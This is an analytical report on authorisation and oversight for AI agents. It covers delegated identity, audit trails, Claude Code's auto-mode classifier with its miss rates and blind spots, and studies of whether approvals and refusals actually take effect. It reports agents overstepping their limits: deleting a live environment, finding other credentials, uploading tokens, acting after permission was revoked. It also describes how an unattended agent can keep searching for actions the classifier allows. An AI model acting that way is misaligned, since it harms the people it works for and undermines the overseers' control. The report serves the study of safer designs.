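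| Overlap | Nothing | Read, update |

Suppose that the agent, like Kiro, concludes that it should delete the live environment and rebuild it. The reporting service's log would contain one of these lines, depending on the scheme:

```
Impersonation
14:02:11 user=maria action=delete target=reports-live result=ALLOWED

Delegation, agent's permissions as broad as Maria's
14:02:11 user=maria actor=repair-agent task=T-418 action=delete target=reports-live result=ALLOWED

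Delegation, overlap enforced
14:02:11 user=maria actor=repair-agent task=T-418 action=delete target=reports-live result=REFUSED
```

Under impersonation, an investigator would start by asking Maria why she deleted the service. Delegation with broad permissions would give the investigator the right starting point, but only the overlap rule would keep the service running.

Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the disruption holds for any tool that inherits the engineer's role. If Kiro had had its own narrower role and AWS had allowed only actions that both roles permitted, the mistake in the engineer's role would not have expanded Kiro's permissions. An administrator could have misconfigured Kiro's role too, but the deletion would then have required two mistakes.

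T is the hardest of the three sets to enforce. An OAuth scope is a list of words, such as `environment:update`, and each service defines what they mean. A service may count replacing an entire environment as an update. The PocketOS case showed how far a token's scope can exceed its purpose. NIST mentions two specifications that could help. Rich Authorization Requests describe a permission in more detail than a scope can, and Transaction Tokens are meant to carry a request's context through a chain of services.

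### Segregation of duties

The missing second approval in the Kiro case was a lapse in segregation of duties, which software companies apply by having one engineer write a change and another review it. If an agent counts as an extension of its operator, the operator's approval of the agent's change is not an independent review, because the operator set the task and may share the agent's assumptions. Peer review adds an independent reviewer, provided the system holds the change until that person decides.

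Finance departments rely on the rule even more. Suppose a company splits the work of paying suppliers among a clerk who enters their bank details, a manager who approves invoices and a treasurer who releases the money. A fraudster who emails the company about a supplier's "new bank account" has to get past all three. The company then sets up a shared agent, and each of the three connects their own account to save time. The agent can now read the email, change the bank details, approve the invoice and release the payment. No administrator decided to give one identity all these powers, and each connection looked reasonable by itself.

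Impersonation makes this especially hard to notice. The payment system may well check that the person who approves a payment is not the one who prepared it, but it can only compare the names it receives:

| Step | Name under impersonation | Names under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the supplier's bank details | Clerk | Clerk, through finance agent |
| Approve the invoice | Manager | Manager, through finance agent |
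| Release the payment | Treasurer | Treasurer, through finance agent |

Under impersonation, the check passes, and an auditor who reads the log sees three people who each did their part. Under delegation, the payment system can compare agents as well as people and refuse the second step. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, notes that ordinary identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, but one agent may act for many users at once.

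Comparing agents can fail as a check when one agent passes work to others. Token exchange can record the whole chain by nesting `act` fields, but Jones and colleagues specify that a system must base its access decisions only on the user and the current agent, with earlier agents recorded for information only. If the finance agent had one sub-agent approve the invoice and another release the payment, a check that follows the standard would treat them as different agents. It is simpler and safer not to give agents that prepare payments the power to release them.

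### What an audit trail must contain

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, warns that when an agent signs in with an employee's credentials, investigators cannot tell from the audit trail whether the employee or the agent took an action. Its members had seen AI assistants sign in this way to document and email systems at private equity firms.

For the Kiro dispute, a log of the agent's tool calls might contain a single relevant line, a request to delete the environment. That would confirm what Kiro did without settling anything that Amazon and its employees disagree about. A fuller record would have these parts:

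- **Principal and task:** who set the task, the exact instruction, and any later changes to it.
- **Agent:** its own identity, with the versions of the model and software. Coalition for Secure AI proposes tying an agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, because both can change between one run and the next.
- **Permissions in force:** the role and token the agent used and what they allowed at that moment. An administrator may correct a faulty role within the hour, and the evidence of the fault disappears unless the system saved it.
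- **Inputs:** the files, messages and pages that the agent read before acting. In the March incident, these would include the outdated wiki.
- **Decision:** who or what approved the action, what the approver saw, and whether a rule approved it automatically.
- **Action and result:** the full request, the affected system's response, and the state before and after.

The result needs to come from the affected system, because an agent's own log only shows what it requested. A request can fail, time out after succeeding, or start a job that runs for hours. An agent that can run programs may also write a script that deletes data, in which case its tool log contains only "run script". The company also has to store the record where the agent has no permission to edit it.

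Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how agents could keep a tamper-proof log of their actions and intent, and how to tie each action to a human authorisation. Intent is the difficult part to record, because an agent's own explanation is weak evidence even in a tamper-proof log, as in the PocketOS case. The instruction, the inputs and the approvals are better evidence.

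A record this complete puts customer data, internal messages and possibly secrets in one place, so it needs its own access limits.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

Stopping an agent ends the program that chooses and sends requests. Revoking a credential tells other systems to refuse it.

Suppose Maria's repair agent exchanges her token at 10:00 for one that the reporting service will accept until 11:00, and passes a copy to a helper agent. At 10:10 an operator stops the repair agent because it is behaving oddly, but the helper is still running and its copy of the token still works. At 10:20 the operator revokes Maria's original token, so nobody can exchange it for new ones. The reporting service may still accept the token from 10:00 for another 40 minutes. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and that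 whether revoking the first also revokes the second depends on how each company has built its system.

Revoking an agent's access without stopping the agent is also risky, because it may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. Some work continues even after both steps because the affected system has already accepted it. A scheduled payment or a queued deletion, for example, has to be cancelled separately.

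Impersonation makes it harder for the operator to decide whether to cut off the agent. If the agent uses Maria's account, revoking its access may also lock her out during the incident, when the company needs her help. Giving the agent a separate identity lets the operator cut off only the agent.

Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to security incidents, advises companies to list in advance every role, key, service account and delegation token that an AI system uses, and to work out what they can isolate without breaking production. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls for ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent. It treats collecting evidence, shutting down the activity and checking containment before a restart as separate practices. The guidance is mainly for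 organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident covers unauthorised financial transactions as well as break-ins.

### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

NIST launched a programme on agents in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes work on industry-led standards, open protocols and research into how agents can prove their identity. The same month, Booth and colleagues proposed a demonstration project on agents inside companies, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They listed existing standards the project might use, including OAuth, the Model Context Protocol, and SCIM for creating and revoking agents' identities across several systems. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked implementations.

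*Back to the Future*, from August, drew on public comments on that proposal. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it, and warns against sharing employees' credentials. At the time, NIST still described the project's publications as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Booth (2026) published the second post in the agent series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on October 27.

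Token exchange is a published IETF standard, but the additions for agents are still drafts by individual contributors. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after about six months unless renewed. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token or to mark what type of entity the actor is. A system that receives a token with an `act` field may therefore be unable to tell an AI agent from an ordinary program. The draft's first version, from April, was due to expire on November 1.

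*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses work that passes through several agents. Token exchange can list earlier actors, but it has no common rules for preserving or checking that list from one exchange to the next. Version 01 of the draft, dated June 15 and expiring December 17, proposes six ways to do this. Until the IETF adopts something like it, a company whose agents call other companies' services has to agree with each of those companies on how to record the chain.

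## Claude Code: asking a person before each action

Amazon defended Kiro partly on the grounds that the agent asks for authorisation before it acts by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began with the same default, showing the user each proposed command or file edit and waiting for a yes or no. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced that default on several plans with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic has published figures on how people used the prompts and how often auto mode makes mistakes, so the two kinds of approval can be compared.

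### What a 93% acceptance rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the company put the figure at 97%. These figures alone don't show that users are careless, because the acceptance rate mostly reflects how often the agent proposes something bad. If 2 of every 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a reviewer who reads everything and refuses only those two accepts 99.8%, while one who approves everything unread accepts 100%. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves around 99% of the actions it checks, a rate that can't be due to fatigue.

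*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of how often people refuse dangerous actions. Anthropic had a research vendor run the test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed six of the 143 that testers refused.

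Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts closely after seeing many harmless ones. The overall refusal rate is less reliable than the decline. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a deleted file, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result.

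Since refusals were rare even early on, fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some prompts also tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents handle files, examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. It counts 80 reports in which the user had let the agent run without prompts and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

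People did better in a shorter and less technical test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on a model's review. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

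The group that set standing rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, letting through 148 of 245. The group that approved each action blocked roughly 60%, about 20 percentage points more. People in the standing-rules group had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask," but when asked, they approved most of the overreaching actions. The tests by Yan and Anthropic differ too much for an exact comparison, but 18 prompts about everyday actions are far easier to judge than a long series of shell commands (typed instructions that run programs).

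By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that people may approve repeatedly out of fatigue rather than preference, so a tool should not treat repeated approval as a lasting choice.

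### The study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise agents outside experiments. The researchers studied whole sessions from one product, Claude Code, and 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from the public API, through which other companies build on Claude. The API calls came from thousands of customers, but the researchers could only examine each call in isolation. Privacy rules kept them from reading the data by hand, so they had Claude label it.

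Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

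That reading is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence about safety. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't count how many interruptions prevented harm. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start, and because the product began with manual approval, some of the change is users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

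In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for highly complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest.

These figures describe one provider's customers, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. An agent that makes hundreds of small file edits also counts for more in the sample than one that makes a single bank transfer. When the researchers checked Claude's labels, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. A person may also be involved without approving the particular action.

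### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and made it generally available on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The company meant it mainly for people who would otherwise switch the prompts off. Anthropic drew examples of what to block from its incident log. Claude had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal by steps the user never authorised, as the PocketOS agent did.

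The original design sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and user rules.** File reads, text searches and other tools that can't change anything run without review, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary programs, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
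3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier, the AI model that decides whether to block an action.

With this system, the PocketOS agent could still have found the Railway token, because ordinary file reads skip the classifier. But its deletion request would have gone to the classifier, whose default rules cover irreversible destruction.

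The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It compares the proposed action with more than twenty block rules, a short list of exceptions and what the user asked for. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations before the check, because the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to allow the action, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

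When Anthropic tested other combinations, the classifier caught less overreach if the explanations and results were included. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

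The review has two stages to keep it fast. The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer and is told to block if in doubt. It looks again and reasons step by step only if it flagged the action. When it blocks an action, the agent is told to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide. Claude Code originally ended the run if no one was available. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a weaker safeguard, in which the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore keep looking for an approach that the classifier allows.

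### Error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overreaching actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged.

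The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias in the set. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same set, which may have made the result look somewhat better than it would on new actions.

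Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. That number is an assumption, as Anthropic gives no rate for ordinary use. The published rates would then give these results:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 0 |
| First stage alone | about 1 | about 850 |
| Both stages | about 3 | about 40 |
| A person who refuses dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did | about 17 | not measured |

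An estimated three dangerous actions would get through, with a confidence interval of two to six. The 40 false alarms are tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to proceed. But about 40 of the 57 blocked actions would be harmless, so a user who looks through the refusals may come to distrust them. A person reviewing every action would face 10,000 prompts.

These counts don't measure how much harm the actions do. The result is good if the three actions that pass each discard an afternoon's work, but one of them could delete a production database.

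### When earlier consent covers too much

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes awaiting review). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the code's shared history, something the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one.

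The classifier can misjudge how much a user has authorized, as people do with each other. A manager who says "sort out the supplier" may want a phone call, but an eager assistant might cancel the contract. The classifier has to infer the limits of its authorization from a conversation that the user mostly wrote without thinking about them. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

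Later versions of auto mode partly address the problem by requiring the user to be specific. The agent may not open a pull request in another organisation's repository unless the user named that target. If a code change would send a secret outside when it runs, the user must have named that effect, not just given permission to save the change.

Consent covers even less in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who overrules a refusal approves only that exact action, for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry and can still refuse it.

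A user's restriction can also lose its effect. If a user types "don't push", auto mode blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If Claude Code cuts the message that contained the restriction, the classifier can no longer apply it. Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule instead, which Claude Code stores outside the conversation and applies in every mode.

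### Changes since mid-2026

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. The December edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says it has since become the built-in starting mode for all interactive terminal sessions. The old default is now called Manual mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on November 12, says non-interactive runs still start in Manual mode.

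In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety data it published are about Claude Code, so they don't show how well the classifier judges an email or a calendar change.

Some of the new evidence comes from outside testers Anthropic engaged. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But with auto mode off and no permission checks, the average success rate against the Claude models was still only 0.09%. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves,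 so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Independent results are less favourable. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared approval systems on 682 coding tasks in which an obvious way of carrying out the request causes harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without any approval system and in 14.8% with auto mode. On a second set of tasks, which hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 71.6% and 62.7%. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the results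 are better evidence about auto mode's design than about its error rate in normal use.

They point out that a reviewer who reads only a command can't know what it will do. The command `make clean && make` deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, lists its effects and shows the list to an AI approver. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. With Caper, harm fell to 6.7% on the first set and 7.8% on the second. It blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks whose tool was harmless.

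Other companies have also moved away from prompting for every action. A common method is to run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach, so that most can run without a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such designs, cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, and notes that Codex and GitHub Copilot take the same approach.

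Codex's Auto-review checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. With it, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that Auto-review catches 90.3% of overeager actions. That is higher than the 83% implied by Anthropic's first test, but the companies used different test cases.

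### Approving each action or being able to intervene

Anthropic argues from its autonomy study that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approval prompts supports its argument where edits are routine. A developer who has to approve hundreds of harmless edits will probably read a dangerous one no more carefully than the rest.

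Intervention works only if the harm develops slowly enough for a person to notice and react. An agent that takes a wrong approach to a program may work on it for half an hour, and the user can stop it at any point and discard the work. The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, took nine seconds. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them.

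Version control, occasional human review and a classifier for the riskier commands are a reasonable combination for edits inside a project. Changes to live systems need more oversight. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for such work and verifies each tool call. Employees at the other two companies make an exception for messages to colleagues, which they want to approve themselves.

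Payments are more like those messages than like edits. A payment takes effect in one tool call, so there is usually no chance to interrupt it. A trial run like Caper's doesn't help, because restoring a container doesn't bring back money already sent. The classifier's error rates come from coding work. If the 17% miss rate also held for payments, the classifier would let through about one unauthorised payment in six.

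But most agents make payments far less often than they edit records. If an agent makes 2,000 edits and three payments in a week, its user can read three approval prompts properly, if each shows the payee, the amount and whether the payment starts a new contract. An organisation can require a prompt before each payment by setting a connected payment tool to "ask" in Claude Code. Auto mode does not override this setting in sessions that receive it.

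Having a person approve each of hundreds of payments a day would bring the fatigue back. The payment system could instead release small payments that match an approved order and refer the rest to a person. It would also need a limit on the total. In simulated attacks described in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent that split a large payment into small ones always succeeded without such a limit and never succeeded with one. Even a well-placed prompt protects the money only if the software then follows the person's decision.

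## A test of whether approvals and refusals take effect

A click on Approve or Reject takes effect only if the model requests the right action, the software that runs the agent carries the request through a pause, and later steps depend on which button the person clicked. Deng, Lu and colleagues tested all of these stages in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026). The models almost always followed the decision, but the software around them was less reliable. One framework dropped half of the approved actions in a test of pausing and resuming, and 4 of 59 public workflows went ahead after a refusal.

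### Refusal safety and authorization completeness

Refusal safety means that a refused effect never happens after the refusal, not even temporarily. Authorization completeness means that an approved action happens within a set number of steps, provided it is still possible and the conditions of the approval still hold.

Suppose a customer approves cancelling order A but refuses to cancel order B. An agent that cancels B violates refusal safety, even if it reinstates B a minute later. An agent that leaves B alone but asks again about A does no damage but leaves the approved work unfinished, which can be serious when the approved action is protective. For example, a manager who has approved blocking two stolen company cards will assume that both are blocked when they may still work.

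In the study's notation, a decision has a version number, because people change their minds. Each version contains a set of approved actions A, a set of refused effects D and the conditions C under which the approval holds. Let τ be the record of a run and done(τ) the actions that the record shows to be complete. The work still pending is

P(τ) = A ∖ done(τ)

where A comes from the latest version of the decision. Let A* be the actions in A that are still possible and whose conditions hold, and let X(τ) be the effects that have occurred since the decision. The two requirements are then

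refusal safety: X(τ) ∩ D = ∅

authorization completeness: A* ⊆ done(τ) by the last permitted step

A test that checks only whether approved actions are completed, or only whether refused ones are prevented, is easy to pass. Deng and colleagues ran two trivial programs on 100 cases. One never acted, so it prevented all 100 refused effects but completed none of the approved actions. The other always acted, so it completed all the approved actions but prevented none of the refused effects.

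### The paired design

Each test case starts from a fixed business state, such as a shop's customers and orders, with an action awaiting a decision. The researchers ran each case twice from that state, once approving the action and once rejecting it. They checked the business records directly, so the result did not depend on what the agent reported or on another model's judgement. If an approved action was missing from the records, they carried it out on a separate copy of the state to confirm that it had been possible.

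Running the test with both Approve and Reject prevents a common mistake, which is to assume that an agent that does nothing after Reject has obeyed. The agent may have been unable to perform the action in the first place, and the Approve run shows whether it could.

### Results for the models

The model tests used shop tools from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. Each of three models faced 100 pairs:

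| Model | Approved cases completed | Refused effects that happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In total, the models carried out 293 of 300 approved actions and none of the 300 refused ones. Each model had no failures in 100 refusals, but its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 3.7%. The agent also carried out no refused actions in 72 further runs that put pressure on it, for example with an urgent shipping deadline or an earlier, broader approval still visible in the conversation.

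The seven unfinished approvals had different causes. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. In another, it confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. In a third, the model found that an exchange would change the price and asked the customer to confirm, which is arguably not a mistake. Deng and colleagues count this case as unfinished work but distinguish it from a plain omission.

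In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, 68 of the approved actions (about 2%) remained unfinished. On matched tasks, restating the exact approved action in the prompt raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, but made no clear difference for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Approvals lost in agent frameworks

An agent framework is the software that passes on a model's tool calls, pauses for approval and then resumes the work. Deng and colleagues replayed tool calls that a model had already generated, to separate the framework's faults from the model's.

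CrewAI, an open-source framework, failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. The fault occurred where parallel branches of a workflow join, or where a router picks the next branch. CrewAI saved the approval but did not reschedule the approved step when it resumed. None of the 672 refused actions ran, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the fault. When the researchers repaired the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran. These runs repeat 42 tasks under different settings, so the fault is well established, but the 50% rate depends largely on which settings the researchers chose.

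Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost approvals that arrived together. In three tasks, the agent proposed two cancellations and the reviewer approved both. When the two approvals came back in one combined reply, ADK carried out only one cancellation, in every task and with each of the three models. When they came back in separate replies, ADK carried out both. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* labels the confirmation feature experimental, but the known limitations it lists concern only two ways of storing sessions, not combined replies. Two other frameworks, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, lost no approvals in replays of the same proposals.

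### Workflows that ran after Reject

The program n8n lets people connect apps into automated workflows, and many users publish theirs for others to copy. Deng and colleagues selected 100 workflows from an archive of 5,606 and could make a fair comparison for 59. They ran each workflow's original logic but replaced outside services with stand-ins that recorded what the workflow would have sent.

When the reviewer clicked Reject, 55 workflows stopped the action and four carried it out. Three of the four never checked which button the reviewer had clicked. Of these, one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. Changing the word to "Pending" fixed the error.

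All four contained an approval step, so an inspector who checked only that the step existed would have passed them. Running each one once and choosing Reject would have exposed the fault. n8n also has a built-in review step for agents' tool calls. According to n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for AI tool calls*, choosing Deny there cancels the action, so whoever builds the workflow doesn't have to add a branch for refusals.

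Four in 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16%, but this is not an estimate for n8n workflows in general. The researchers looked for workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, and published examples may differ from what companies run internally. They also chose the model cases because those cases were risky, so the study doesn't measure how often these faults occur in companies. It is still good evidence that the faults exist and of how they arise.

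### A transfer approved on a condition

An approval can also go out of date while the agent is paused. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated banking tools in Agno, another framework. A person approved a transfer only if a reserve would remain in the account, and another authorised payment settled before the agent resumed. With illustrative amounts, suppose a treasurer approves a $5,000 transfer on condition that at least $4,000 stays in the account:

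| Event | Balance | What the transfer would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The treasurer approves the transfer | $10,000 | $5,000, so the condition holds |
| Another authorised payment of $3,000 settles | $7,000 | $2,000, so the condition fails |
| The agent resumes and the transfer runs | $2,000 | |

The account ends up $2,000 below the reserve. Agno executed the transfer in all four runs of this kind with each of the three models. Both payments had approval, and no component misread a decision. The transfer left A* when its condition failed, so authorization completeness no longer required it. The treasurer never refused it, so it was not in D either, and the agent should have stopped and asked again.

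In another test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one in a follow-up chat message. Agno executed the first transfer before it processed the message.

Real products have had related faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about faults, all since fixed, in Cursor, Claude Code and another agent product, OpenClaw. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments the dialog had not shown. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user approved a script, and the product ran it after somebody had rewritten it.

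Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes. The prompt told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner then withdrew the approval or changed a condition without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With an explicit notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the agents had to look up the current status themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authority in two runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 22, mostly because Sonnet seldom checked.

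The system that applies the change therefore has to check permission. In one test, agents fixed a bug and tried to publish the result after the owner had silently revoked permission. A release service that checked only the state of the code published all 12 of the revoked changes from the three strongest models. A service that also checked permission at publication published none of them. In 11 of the 12 refused runs, the agent then published to a test environment for which it had separate permission, so the refusal did not have to end the task.

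### Tying an approval to one action

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that before companies used agents, the person who approved a code change usually also held the login that merged it. Now a person may approve the change while an agent holds the credential that merges it, and the merge need not depend on the approval. An audit trail entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't restore that dependence, because the merge can go ahead whether or not the entry exists.

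In this design, a separate program holds the credential and refuses to act without a matching approval record. So far, the design has been tested only on synthetic plans and by reconstructing records from past work, not in a live approval system.

The approval has to name the exact parameters, because permission to "pay the supplier" leaves the amount and the bank account open. According to *Approve What, Exactly?*, European payment rules already require a customer's authentication code to be specific to the amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

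An approval should also work only once. Two copies of an agent may present the same approval at the same moment, and both will succeed unless the systems that check it share a record of its use. But Bindschaedler and colleagues allow a company to reuse an earlier decision, which could reduce approval fatigue. The policy and the content must match exactly, the reviewer must still have the right to approve, and the system writes a new record each time.

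An expiry time limits how long an unused approval can do harm. Santos-Grueiro describes an approval service that issues a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the target system uses up as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires. A shorter life reduces this risk, but the reservation may then expire before a slow task can use it.

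The system needs to recheck the conditions in the same operation that makes the change. If a program reads the balance and sends the transfer a second later, another payment can settle in between.

### Retrying after a lost response

Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection times out. The payment may have failed, it may have gone through without the confirmation reaching the agent, or it may still be pending. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, or leave the supplier unpaid if it gives up.

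In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on such failures in 25,930 simulated runs. When the action had already taken effect and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Their check found nothing, so they sent the request again, and both requests took effect.

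Li proves that checking the account before retrying cannot by itself prevent duplicates unless the longest possible delay is known. Until a delayed request arrives, the account looks the same as if the request had been lost, so an agent that eventually retries lost requests will also retry delayed ones. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

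The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. In Li's tests, offering keys on every write action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. In the delayed-request tests, duplicates came only from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

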